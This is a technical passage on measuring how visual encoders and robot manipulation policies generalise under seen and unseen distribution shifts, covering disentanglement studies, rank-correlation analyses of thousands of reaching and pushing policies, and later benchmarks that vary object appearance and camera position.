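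Dittadi's reconstructed images suggest why the benefit disappears. When the cube had a colour missing from D, the decoder often drew it with the wrong rotation, even when the encoder separated the factors perfectly on familiar colours. An encoder that separates the factors on its training distribution may not separate them elsewhere.

Noise in the training images had the opposite pattern of effects. It substantially reduced errors on unseen shifts and had no effect on seen ones. The noise combined a fine grain, independent for every colour value of every pixel, with broad light and dark patches. With this noise, predictors located the cube in real photographs with a mean error below 5 per cent of the range on each axis, or about 1.1 cm. The result supports the distinction between OOD1 and OOD2, because a change meant to make the encoder more robust helped only when the encoder faced something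 new. However, Dittadi and colleagues had designed the patches to resemble the effects of complex lighting in the real images, so those images somewhat resembled the training data. The improvement on new cube colours is clearer evidence, since the noise did not imitate any colour.

These older results come from autoencoders with about 16 million parameters, trained on a single simulated scene. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024), a later study of synthetic and real images, notes that most tests of disentanglement still used synthetic or simulated data, and that the value of disentanglement in real scenes with clutter and occlusion was poorly understood. The correlations may not hold for much larger encoders, but the procedure works for any encoder whose training data the tester controls.

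### Fresh images, matched predictors and distance

An OOD1 test uses the same images the encoder trained on. An encoder that trained on single images, with 64 images per step for 400,000 steps, processed each of the million training images about 26 times. It may represent those images better than new images with the same colours. The effect is probably small with a million training images, but it could be large for an encoder that trained on a few thousand.

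The formal definitions do not cover fresh images of this kind. A newly rendered cube in a familiar colour is not in D, so it is not OOD1, and it does not come from a different distribution, so it is not OOD2 either. Dittadi's thesis describes OOD1 more broadly as the case in which the encoder is still in distribution, which does cover fresh images. This broader definition is better for testing because users will give the system images the encoder was not trained on. Policies trained on these encoders get fresh images automatically, since the simulator renders each scene as the finger moves.

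The OOD1 and OOD2 scores are also hard to compare because the predictors had different training data. They trained on one or four colours for the OOD1 tests and on all eight for the OOD2 tests. Training on more colours may make a predictor less sensitive to colour, so the difference between the scores does not isolate the effect of taking the encoder out of distribution. It would be better to train one set of predictors on four colours and test them on both the other four colours in D and the four missing from D.

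The term "disjoint" also doesn't specify how far the test images are from the training images. Three of the hues missing from D (30°, 90° and 240°) are only 30° from the nearest hue in D, while yellow, at 60°, is twice as far. Dittadi gives yellow as an example of a colour so unlike the training colours that the encoder is especially likely to fail. An average over the four hues can hide such a failure. If the errors were 0.04 for three hues and 0.20 for yellow (invented figures), the mean would be 0.08, which is double the error on the three hues and less than half the error on yellow. Testers should therefore report the error for each new value separately, along with its distance from the nearest value in D.

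Hue angle is only a rough measure of distance, since the encoder receives pixel values and may respond more strongly to some changes in hue than to others. There is not even a rough measure for real photographs because, as Dittadi points out, the dataset's seven factors cannot describe the difference between simulation and reality. Describing it would require additional factors for lighting and surface characteristics.

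### New combinations of familiar values

Suppose that D contains red cubes everywhere in the arena but blue cubes only in the left half. A blue cube on the right has a familiar colour and a familiar position, but the encoder has never trained on the two together. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives a formal condition for such cases. For two factors X and Y with values x and y,

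p(X = x) > 0, p(Y = y) > 0, but p(X = x, Y = y) = 0.

This is an unseen shift under the set definitions, because the test images are outside D and have a different distribution. But a tester who checked the lists of colours and positions separately would find both values and call it a seen shift.

The same paper argues that a truly disentangled representation should handle new combinations easily, because each factor has its own part of the representation and each value is familiar on its own. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lost in Latent Space* and found that disentanglement was not enough. They removed a block of combinations from each of three sets of images of simple objects. In one set, squares never appeared in the right half of the image, although ellipses and hearts did. The models learned highly disentangled representations of the training images, typically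 scoring above 0.95. When given a square on the right, they usually redrew an object in the correct place but with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse.

The fault could have been in the decoder, so Montero and colleagues also examined the representations. The encoder had placed the new combinations in the wrong region, often overlapping with combinations from training. The same errors appeared when they removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values directly, which forces a separate output for each factor. In a third test, they froze a decoder that had already trained on every combination and retrained only the encoder on data without the missing block, but this also failed.

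The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how much the tester removes from the training data. Montero and colleagues found earlier that disentangled models coped when training lacked one exact combination of all the factors, but failed when it lacked every image within a certain range of values for two factors. This explains why the finger's encoders could work at all. Nearly every new image is a new exact combination, but D contains similar scenes on all sides of it. Removing all blue cubes from the right half would be a much harder test.

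The choice of factors matters too. The models succeeded when the missing combinations paired certain floor colours with certain wall colours, or an object's shape with a background colour. Montero and colleagues argue that success depends on whether the two factors interact. The encoder can learn floor colour and wall colour independently because they affect separate pixels, but it has to learn how shape and position combine because they jointly determine the same pixels.

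However, interaction cannot fully explain the failures. In another of their tests, which repeated an earlier study, the training images showed circles everywhere except in the middle. Horizontal and vertical position jointly determine which pixels a circle covers, yet the encoder correctly placed circles in the middle. It failed when the images contained two shapes and only one was missing from the middle. All the failures in the main experiments also involved shape. A cube's colour and position affect the same pixels too, but Montero and colleagues did not test that pair, so it is uncertain whether the finger's encoder would fail on a blue cube on the right.

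Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of models in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. They compared a random split with three kinds of shift, and each training set contained about 30 per cent of the images.

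- Composition: every value appears in training, but certain combinations do not.
- Interpolation: training omits values at regular intervals within a factor's range.
- Extrapolation: training omits all values above a threshold.

Performance fell sharply on all three shifts in the most realistic set, made up of real photographs of objects attached to a robot finger. On a simpler set of coloured shapes in a room, the models largely handled composition and interpolation but not extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places, so a model can read most factors from fixed spots in the image. This fits Montero's explanation, since those factors mostly affect separate pixels.

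When Schott and colleagues shifted one factor at a time in further tests, the models misjudged that factor, usually by predicting a value too close to the training average, but still predicted the other factors fairly accurately. The transfer score leaves out the shifted factor, so many of these models would score as robust. That is reasonable if the task doesn't need the shifted factor, such as the colour of a cube to be pushed, but misleading if the factor is the cube's position. With the finger's encoders, errors were less confined to the shifted factor, since a new colour often disturbed the rotation as well. It is therefore worth reporting the error on the shifted factor separately from the error on the others.

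In a test of new combinations, no single value is new, so there is no reason to exclude any factor from the score. A score that left out shape would have missed most of the errors that Montero and colleagues found.

Disentanglement had a limited benefit in this study too. Its correlation with performance was 0.63, which Schott and colleagues call weak, and it varied between datasets and splits. The predictor generalised almost perfectly when they gave it an artificial representation that remained disentangled on the test images. The main difficulty was therefore obtaining such a representation for new images.

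More recent work looks at which training data produce this kind of representation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images, the number of concepts and the share of combinations that training covered. More images alone did not drive generalisation to new combinations, but more diverse data did. Wider coverage pushed models towards an additive representation, in which each concept contributes its own vector. For colour c and position s,

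r(c, s) = u(c) + v(s)

A system with this structure can work out a missing combination from three familiar ones:

r(blue, right) = r(blue, left) + r(red, right) − r(red, left)

Uselis and colleagues prove that this structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. For example, eight colours and 30 positions make 240 combinations, but a well-chosen 37 are enough to determine all the sums. An encoder may still fail to output the right sum for an image it has never processed, as Montero's models did. Large pretrained image models, including CLIP, did better than chance in the 2025 tests but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

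*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relation between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as an open debate, and notes that Montero's studies covered only some types of model. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on interacting factors because existing methods are known to handle them poorly.

A combination can also be present but rare in training. If 1 per cent of the blue cubes in D were on the right, compared with half of those in the test set, the encoder would have trained on every combination but on few examples of one of them. Labelling that combination "seen" would be correct but not very informative, so a report should also give the number of training images that contain it. Dittadi lists changes in the correlation between factors, such as this one, as a further kind of shift to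 test in models that represent each object separately.

### A fuller set of tests

More test sets can close the gaps in the original design. The table is for one set of predictors, trained on the four highest hues in D, as in OOD1-B.

| Test set | Test images | Compare with | A higher error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images from D in the predictors' colours, but not in D₁ | – | – |
| 2 | Fresh images in the same colours | 1 | The encoder works best on its exact training images |
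| 3 | Fresh images in the other four colours of D | 2 | The predictors are sensitive to colour |
| 4 | Fresh images in a colour close to one in D | 3 | The encoder handles new colours poorly |
| 5 | Fresh images in a colour far from any in D | 4 | The encoder gets worse with distance |
| 6 | Fresh images of a familiar colour in a part of the arena where D never had it | 2 | The system cannot combine familiar values |

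Test set 6 requires a second encoder, trained on D without the chosen combinations. The comparison with test set 2 should use this encoder for both sets. If D still contains the combinations and only D₁ lacks them, the same images test a shift the encoder has already seen.

Comparing test sets 3 and 4 needs care because a colour that is new to the encoder can still be close to the predictors' training colours in D₁. Blue, at 240°, is missing from D but is only 30° from two colours in D₁. Green, at 120°, is in D but is 90° from the nearest colour in D₁, so a higher error on green than on blue would not mean that unseen shifts are easier than seen ones. A fairer comparison is between blue and the hue at 180°, which is in D and also 30° from the nearest colour in D₁.

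## Testing a complete robot policy under both kinds of shift

The small predictors in the tests above only estimate where the cube is. A robot policy has to act on such estimates many times in a row, and it learns from a reward instead of correct answers. Träuble and colleagues tested whether the predictors' errors indicate how well complete policies cope with the same shifts.

### Encoders, policies and tasks

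They used 240 encoders with a selection of the settings that Dittadi and colleagues had tried, including training with and without noise.

Träuble and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained policies with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each of the 240 encoders, they trained 20 reaching policies that differed only in their random start. Pushing takes about ten times as much computation, so they trained pushing policies for only 96 encoders, ten for each, which brought the total to 5,760 policies. They trained a second set of the same size with L1 regularisation, which penalises the weights in the first layer and pushes those of unhelpful inputs towards zero. The 11,520 policies took about 87 years of processor time.

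In the reaching task, the reward at step t is

r(t) = −750 × [d(t) − d(t−1)]

where d is the distance between the fingertip and the cube. Over a whole attempt the intermediate distances cancel, so the total is 750 × [d(start) − d(end)], and only the net progress counts. The pushing reward has a similar term for the fingertip's approach to the cube, a smaller one for the cube's approach to the goal, and a bonus for overlap with the goal position.

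Success is also scored on a scale. A reaching attempt scores 0 if the finger ends no closer than it began and 100 per cent if it touches the centre of a face of the cube. A finger that starts 20 cm from that point and stops 1 cm short scores 95 per cent. An average success of 95 per cent therefore does not mean that 95 per cent of attempts succeeded. In pushing, success is the share of the cube's volume that overlaps the goal, and the task looks solved at about 80 per cent.

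The policies practised with four of the encoder's eight colours and then faced seven test environments:

1. A cube in the four practised colours.
2. A cube in the encoder's other four colours (OOD1, a seen shift).
3. A cube in four colours missing from the encoder's training images (OOD2-sim, an unseen shift).
4. A sphere in the practised colours.
5. A sphere in the encoder's other four colours.
6. A sphere in the colours missing from the encoder's training images.
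7. The real robot (OOD2-real).

The last four are also unseen shifts. The sphere appeared only in the reaching task.

### Rank correlation

Nearly every policy learned its task, and the reaching policies were almost perfect in training. The open question was which measurements, taken before a test, would identify the encoders and policies that do best in it. Träuble and colleagues answered it with Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value with its position in the ordering and measures how well two orderings agree. Without ties, the formula is

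ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five encoders rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on some measurement and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on reward. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high, yet the encoder with the best measurement is not the one with the best reward. The formula also ignores the size of the gaps, so ρ would still be 0.8 if the worst encoder's policy failed completely.

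### What predicted reward under each shift

Reward in training correlated with reward under the seen shift only. The same was true of reconstruction quality and of how accurately small neural networks predicted the scene's factors on familiar images. These measurements come from conditions covered by the encoder's training data, so they contain little information about how it behaves under other conditions.

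The generalisation score (GS) does test the encoder on shifted data. It is the negative of the transfer score described earlier, so higher is better. GS-OOD1 uses new colours that were in the encoder's training data, GS-OOD2-sim uses colours that were not, and GS-OOD2-real uses photographs of the real robot. The table gives rank correlations for fully trained reaching policies with L1 regularisation.

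| Measurement of the encoder | Reward under the seen shift (OOD1) | Reward under the unseen shift (OOD2-sim) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | −0.36 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy of factor predictors on familiar images | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| GS-OOD1 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| GS-OOD2-sim | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| GS-OOD2-real | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Disentanglement (DCI) | 0.13 | −0.03 |

A generalisation score predicted reward only under its own kind of shift. GS-OOD1 had no relation to reward with unseen colours, even though both involve only a change of cube colour. Scores on real photographs, however, predicted reward with unseen simulated colours quite well. These two shifts look very different, but both take the encoder outside its training data.

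The prediction was much stronger for the unseen shift. For the seen shift, the correlation of 0.48 is not far above the 0.34 for plain accuracy on familiar images. When Träuble and colleagues compared encoders of similar accuracy, the link disappeared for these regularised policies, though it remained for policies without regularisation. A developer who expects only seen shifts may therefore gain little from the extra test. On pushing, most correlations were weaker, but those between generalisation scores and reward under the matching shift remained strong.

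Most of the predictive power came from the cube's position and rotation, which the policy has to get from the image. Accuracy measured with neural networks like those in the policy correlated with reward under the seen shift, but accuracy measured with boosted decision trees had no significant correlation with reward under either shift.

### Disentanglement with informativeness held fixed

Some measures of disentanglement correlated weakly with reward under the seen shift. This could be because storing the factors separately helps a policy, or only because disentangled encoders also tend to retain more information about the scene. For instance, an encoder that has lost the cube's rotation is both less informative and less disentangled. Träuble and colleagues separated the two explanations as follows.

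1. Measure each encoder's informativeness, defined as the accuracy with which small neural networks predict the scene's factors from its output on familiar images.
2. For each encoder, find the five encoders with the most similar accuracy, and average the reward that policies earned with them. This average is the reward to expect at that level of informativeness.
3. Subtract the expected reward from the actual reward to get the residual.
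4. Compute the rank correlation between disentanglement and the residual.

In an invented example, one encoder has a disentanglement score of 0.95 and a reward of 130, while encoders of similar accuracy average 128. A second encoder has a disentanglement score of 0.40 and a reward of 100, while encoders similar to it in accuracy average 99. The more disentangled encoder earns 30 more reward, but the residuals are 2 and 1, so almost all of that advantage is expected from its informativeness.

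In the real data, the weak positive correlations vanished after this adjustment for informativeness. Träuble and colleagues conclude that disentanglement in itself does not seem useful for generalisation in these tasks. This conclusion treats informativeness as a separate cause. If disentanglement makes an encoder more informative, the adjustment removes a real benefit along with the spurious one. Any such benefit would be small, however, because the correlations were weak even before the adjustment.

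The result is less favourable than the one for small predictors, which reliably had low errors under seen shifts when the encoder was perfectly disentangled. A policy network has no built-in tendency to use separate factors separately, and L1 regularisation was partly meant to encourage this. It improved generalisation under both kinds of shift, but the improvement did not depend on disentanglement. It also noticeably reduced training reward in pushing.

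Batra (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, reports better results from combining disentangled representations with associative memory, which matches an unfamiliar input to stored patterns. The resulting policies handled visual changes in simulation and on a real robot without further training. The benefit of disentanglement may depend on a downstream component that can use the separate factors, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding.

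### A sphere in place of the cube

Träuble and colleagues found that policies handled the sphere well, although shape never varied in the encoder's training images. In the colours the policies had trained on, every policy tested brought the finger to within 5 cm of the sphere on average, and mean success was about 95 per cent. In the other four colours from the encoder's training images, more than 98.5 per cent of policies met the 5 cm threshold. In colours absent from those images, almost 70 per cent did, and mean success was above 80 per cent.

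Reaching requires the object's location but not its shape. An encoder that represents the sphere as a cube in the same place, with some arbitrary rotation, still gives the policy the location. An unseen shift therefore need not harm task performance, and good performance under one does not prove that the encoder represents the new condition correctly. A predictor of the object's shape would presumably have failed on the same images.

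The sphere was also fixed in place. A loose sphere rolls, so pushing one would change the physics as well as the image, and the reaching result gives no reason to expect success at pushing. Among the spheres, unfamiliar colour hurt performance far more than unfamiliar shape, although both count as unseen. This is probably because an unfamiliar colour can disturb the encoder's estimate of position, which the task needs.

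### Trials on the real robot

In their first trials on a real robot, Träuble and colleagues tested 960 reaching policies, built on 96 encoders, with a red cube in two positions. They did not train the policies further or use domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator's appearance or physics during training so that reality looks like one more variation. Many policies still came close to the cube. Policies tended to do best if they had earned high reward on unseen colours in simulation, or if their encoders had high generalisation scores, especially on real photographs. Reconstruction error on simulated images predicted success less well, but it requires no labels. Encoders trained with noise transferred better.

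They then picked 50 policies with high GS-OOD2-real scores and tested them with green and blue cubes in four positions. About 80 per cent of these policies placed the finger less than 5 cm from the cube. A 5 cm threshold is fairly loose, because the cube's position varies over only 22 cm along each axis, and it would not be enough for a task that requires contact. The 80 per cent figure also combines results for green, which was among the encoder's simulated colours, and pure blue, which was not.

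Träuble and colleagues describe these results as zero-shot, which is accurate for training, since neither network's weights changed after simulation, but real data did influence the choice of policies. The 50 policies were in the trial because their encoders did well on GS-OOD2-real, which is measured on labelled photographs of the same robot. The 80 per cent figure is therefore an estimate for a system selected with real data. How much the selection contributed is unknown, because the trial did not test 50 randomly chosen policies with green and blue cubes for comparison. The 960 policies in the red-cube trial are better evidence of transfer without real data, since nobody had selected them for their scores on real images. A developer who wants to avoid real labels altogether can select by GS-OOD2-sim, which also correlated with success on the real robot.

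The evidence for pushing is more limited. Träuble and colleagues again selected policies with high GS-OOD2-real scores, this time only those using encoders trained with noise, and recorded successful episodes with several goals and cube colours. The recordings show that a policy trained in simulation can push a real cube to a goal, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

### How far the correlations reach

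All the encoders in the study are small autoencoders trained on one scene, and all the policies control one finger in two simple tasks. Träuble and colleagues expected other encoders and learning algorithms to follow similar trends, but warned that their conclusions cannot be transferred directly to other applications.

A correlation across many models also has limits as a basis for choosing one. It supports ranking the encoders but doesn't give their success rates, so the encoder with the highest score may still be too poor to use. The correlation may also come mostly from differences between groups. Half the encoders had trained with noise, which improved both the generalisation scores and the rewards under unseen shifts. A score that only separated these two halves would correlate with reward, but it wouldn't help a tester choose among encoders that had all trained with noise. To rule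 this out, the tester would have to compute the correlation within each half.

Twenty policies shared each encoder in the reaching task, and ten shared each encoder in the pushing task. Thousands of policies make the average reward for each encoder more precise, but the evidence about which encoder properties matter comes from 240 encoders for reaching and 96 for pushing.

### Later tests on larger encoders

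More recent studies have applied similar measurements to encoders pretrained on large image collections. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared nine of these encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They trained linear models to predict the state of a simulated scene from each encoder's output: the position, orientation, size and material of objects, the lighting, and the robot's pose. They then trained policies on the frozen encoders in three simulators.

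Accuracy in reading the state had an average Pearson correlation of 0.75 with policy success. Accuracy in classifying photographs, estimating depth or outlining objects had average correlations near zero. In one simulator, the state-reading test took about four minutes per encoder, while training and evaluating a policy took about 30 hours.

Dong and colleagues also describe an encoder whose policy did worse than its overall score suggested. The encoder, called MAE, learns by filling in hidden parts of images. It scored high in one environment because it was best at reading object pose and shape, but those properties were poor predictors of success there. The properties that mattered differed between simulators, so a single average over all properties can mislead, just as joint angles would add little to a score for the finger.

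They also repeated two of the tasks on a real arm with five encoders, and found that accuracy in the simulated version correlated with real success about as strongly as it did with simulated success. But the correlation with real success was below the threshold of about 0.88 needed for statistical significance at the 5 per cent level with only five encoders. The policies had also trained on 100 real demonstrations per task, so unlike the finger experiment, this did not test transfer from simulation.

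*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gives less encouraging results. It tested 20 encoders on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, in the simulators RoboCasa and RoboTwin. Among the encoders that are not part of a language model, lower error in reading the robot's own joint state was associated with higher success (rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.62). Error in reading object positions, measured on four RoboTwin tasks, had a correlation of −0.54 with success. Adding three image-text models to the comparison weakened that correlation to −0.05, while those for the robot's joint state stayed at about −0.5.

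For the finger, the cube's pose was the useful factor and the joint angles were not. The results may differ because the finger's policy gets its joint angles from sensors, whereas the standard policies in HIVE-Bench get only images and have to work out the robot's state from them. This fits Dittadi's suggestion that a simple prediction task is informative about a policy to the extent that both need the same information from the representation. This difference in inputs does not explain why object position stopped being useful once the image-text models were included.

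One of the strongest measurements in HIVE-Bench was the error in predicting the robot's command from two images taken 16 steps apart. On RoboTwin, the five encoders with the lowest error included one whose success rate was within half a percentage point of the best. On RoboCasa, choosing encoders by this error did worse than choosing at random. Liang and colleagues conclude that no measurement they tried is stable enough to replace testing the policy itself.

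Fine-tuning raised success on RoboTwin for all five encoders they tested, but made four of them worse at representing object position. When they pooled frozen and fine-tuned encoders, the command-prediction error had a correlation of −0.80 with success, compared with −0.40 among the fine-tuned encoders alone. Most of the pooled correlation came from the difference between the two groups. The noisy and noise-free encoders could have caused the same problem in the finger study. Dong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning tends to change the ranking of encoders, but their measurement still correlated with success when they repeated it on fine-tuned encoders.

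Some newer measurements need no labels for the scene. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checks whether recorded scenes that are close together in a model's representation also led to similar robot movements. This agreement correlated with success at 0.72 in simulation, across 12 vision-language-action models, and at 0.83 on real robots, across five policies. By contrast, in a set of eight image-text models that researchers later turned into robot policies, scores on questions about images had almost no relation to the policies' success.

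None of these three studies repeats the finger study's central test, which scores the encoder under a stated seen or unseen shift and then tests the policy under the same shift. They support the idea that scene information matters for control, but they are weaker evidence about robustness, because a measurement on familiar images failed to predict the finger's reward under unseen shifts. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation? (2023)* did look at robustness. It found that vision transformers, a common type of encoder, generalised better under visual shifts if their internal features separated objects well without being trained to do so. Dong and colleagues found that a trained version of that measurement predicted success well in only one simulator, but they were mostly predicting ordinary success, so the two results do not directly conflict.

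### Selecting an encoder

The finger study suggests a procedure for choosing an encoder before training many policies. Learning to reach took about 1,000 times as much computation as learning factor prediction, so testing even hundreds of encoders takes little computation by comparison. The steps below adapt an outline by Dittadi to allow for the problems above.

1. List the information that the policy must get from the image. For the finger it is the cube's position and rotation. If the policy has no joint sensors, add the robot's own pose.
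2. Decide whether the expected shift is new to the encoder, and collect labelled images of that kind of shift. For use on a real robot, photographs from that robot are best. Set some conditions aside, such as certain colours or positions, and do not use them for selection.
3. Train small predictors on labelled images from familiar conditions, using the same kind of network as the policy.
4. Compute the generalisation score on the shifted images, using only the factors from step 1. Compare encoders within groups that had the same type of training as well as across all of them.
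5. Keep several of the best encoders, plus a few chosen at random. Train policies on each with several random starts, and test them in simulation under an unseen shift. If the final system will fine-tune its encoder, do so here too.
6. Test the best policies on the real robot in the conditions set aside in step 2, along with some policies built on the randomly chosen encoders. The difference between the two groups is an estimate of what the selection gained, which the trial with 50 policies could not provide.

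## Varying object appearance and the scene around it

An encoder's generalisation score depends on labelled images of the shift the robot will face, and someone has to design that shift. This was simple for the finger, because the simulator could change the cube's hue and nothing else. Benchmarks for current robot policies apply the same idea to kitchens and tabletops full of objects. They change one visible property at a time, such as the colour of a bowl or the position of a camera, and measure how far a policy's success rate falls. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on image-text models.

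### Building a test for one factor

The task and the rule for success must stay the same. If the task is to push the cube to a goal, the same overlap with the goal must count as success for a red cube and a purple one. The task must also remain possible, which needs checking in a scene with many objects. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of altered tabletop tasks in simulation, went through six rounds of review to check this. In each round, a policy attempted all 1,648 tasks twice, and the reviewers watched the videos for blocked paths, misplaced objects and changes that had not taken effect.

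The tester chooses a factor to vary and a range of values for it. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) drew new colours from a set of 20 and new textures from a set of 213. It set the size range separately for each task, because a size that works in one scene can make another task impossible. The handled object could be up to 25 per cent larger or smaller than usual in a basketball task, but only 5 per cent in a hockey task.

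Success rates usually fall further when a shift covers a wider range. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, trained and tested simulated policies with the camera up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm from its usual position along each axis. The drop in success at new positions roughly doubled as the range widened. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made much larger changes, moving the camera to as much as twice its usual distance and swinging it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. A result such as "camera position is harder than lighting" therefore holds only for the ranges the tester chose.

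Test values should also differ from training values. Xie and colleagues split 162 textures evenly between training and testing, and used 70 of their 170 distractor objects only for testing.

To measure the loss, the tester needs an unshifted baseline in which the same policy attempts the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same spread of starting positions. The simplest measure is the baseline success rate minus the shifted one, which can mislead when baselines differ. A policy that falls from 90 to 60 per cent loses 30 points and one that falls from 30 to 20 per cent loses 10, but both have lost a third of their successes. A report should therefore give both rates as well as the difference.

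Part of any drop from a model's score on LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, to its score on LIBERO-Plus may come from how the LIBERO-Plus tasks were selected. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks from the 40 in LIBERO and removed those that all or most of their models solved, which left 10,030. The effect seems small for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the main models, which succeeded on 59.7 per cent of the camera tasks before the selection and 56.4 per cent after it. Fei and colleagues also graded the tasks' difficulty by how many of four models solved them, so those four models fail every task at the hardest level by definition.

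The number of attempts limits how small a drop in success rate a test can detect. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, ran 200 attempts for each combination of task and change, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points when the success rate is 50 per cent. Xie and colleagues made 12 attempts in each setting on their real robot, so one lucky grasp raised the success rate by more than eight points.

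### Separating the object from the scene

| Benchmark | Scale | Changes to the handled object | Changes to the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| THE COLOSSEUM | 20 tasks, 14 factors | Colour, texture, size, friction, mass | Table, background, light, distractors, camera |
| Colosseum V2 | 28 tasks, 19 perturbations | Colour, texture, size, starting pose | Table, background, light, distractors, camera |
| LIBERO-Plus | 10,030 tasks, seven dimensions | Starting pose only | Table, background, light, distractors, camera, image noise |
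| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | 42 changes, 8 test tasks | Colour, texture, size, shape, replacement, pose | Table, light, clutter, occlusion, camera, image quality |

Both Colosseum benchmarks also distinguish the object that the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, from the object that receives it, such as a rack. LIBERO-Plus never changes the appearance of the handled object, so a high average score on it is no evidence that a policy can pick up a bowl of a new colour.

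Changes in colour and texture isolate vision best, because a change in size or shape usually alters how the object must be handled as well as how it looks, and can make the task easier. Morgan and colleagues found that success stayed the same or rose with larger objects, for instance because a bigger banana is easier to scoop up. The finger could reach an unfamiliar sphere because reaching requires only a location, but grasping also depends on the object's shape.

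### Early results on which changes are hardest

Xie and colleagues trained a policy on about 115,000 real demonstrations and tested it on picking up six objects from a countertop. It succeeded in 91.7 per cent of attempts without changes, 88.9 per cent with new backgrounds, 83.3 per cent with new lighting and 80.6 per cent with new distractor objects. Success fell to 52.8 per cent with new table textures and 45.8 per cent with new camera angles. The new backgrounds and table textures came from the same patterned papers, so the difference in success between them probably depends on where the pattern appeared.

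The order of difficulty partly reflects the training data. The demonstrations came from several locations with varied backgrounds, but all used the same camera angle. In the team's simulator, where the training data did not favour backgrounds in this way, new backgrounds were harder than new distractors or lighting. Increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the largest loss from 40 points to less than 10.

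Pumacay and colleagues found a different order of difficulty a year later. They trained five models on unaltered scenes in another simulator, and the models' success fell by 30 to 50 per cent under the changes. Distractors, the colour of the target object and lighting reduced success the most, although distractors and lighting had only mild effects on Xie's robot.

### The order of difficulty for current models

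Camera position is still the hardest visible factor in most current tests. In LIBERO-Plus, changing it reduced all ten models' success rates more than changing the lighting, background, image noise or object layout did. The losses ranged from 19 points for π0-FAST to 91 points for UniVLA. The mildest of these changes varied by model: new background textures were the mildest for only four of the ten, and they reduced WorldVLA's success rate by 65 points.

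*LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers newer policies and also changes the handled object. The table gives success rates for four of its 17 policies, averaged over its four groups of tasks. The first three are VLAs, and the fourth, Cosmos Policy, builds on a model trained to generate video.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Colour or texture of the target or receiving object | 94% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
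| Size or proportions of the target | 91% | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| Another object in place of the target | 50% | 51% | 48% | 54% |
| Target moved or turned | 36% | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| Table texture | 93% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Clutter | 90% | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Similar objects nearby | 90% | 88% | 85% | 88% |
| Camera position or angle | 15% | 0% | 16% | 38% |

Object colour was among the most damaging factors in 2024, but changing it lowers these policies' scores by at most about four points. Changing the table texture has a similarly mild effect, although it nearly halved success on Xie's robot. The benchmarks differ in tasks, simulators and ranges, so the improvement may not come entirely from better policies.

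Replacing the target gives an average of about 50 per cent, but on the two tasks that involve putting a packaged food in a basket, 15 of the 17 policies never succeeded with the replacement. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts, so the tasks were possible. A replacement can differ in colour, shape and the grip it needs, so the score alone does not show which difference caused the failures.

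A policy can score well with new colours without good vision. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that repeated the usual grasp after the testers had moved the target, swapped it for another object or removed it. Changing the colour doesn't affect a policy that reaches for a remembered place. This may account for part of OpenVLA-OFT's 94 per cent, since its success fell to 36 per cent when the target moved. A colour test is therefore more informative if the object's position varies widely between attempts.

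"Camera position" also covers different changes in different benchmarks. One version of OpenVLA-OFT uses only an external camera, while the standard version also uses one on the robot's wrist. Under camera changes on LIBERO-Plus, the version without the wrist camera succeeded 17 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the standard one. On LIBERO-Pro2.0 it did far better than the standard one, at 65 against 15 per cent. This is probably because LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so the wrist view stays reliable, whereas LIBERO-Pro2.0 can shift other cameras too. Camera changes also cut the success rate of an older model, π0, from 94 to 16 per cent on LIBERO-Plus but only from 64 to 59 per cent on LIBERO-Pro2.0.

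Training on one kind of camera change did not help with another. Fei and colleagues further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, with camera angles that differed from the test angles by 5 degrees. Success on their camera tasks rose from 56 to 93 per cent, but the same further-trained model succeeded in only about 10 per cent of attempts under the camera changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. A developer should therefore specify which camera, and what range of its movements, such a policy is robust to.

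### Changes made during a run

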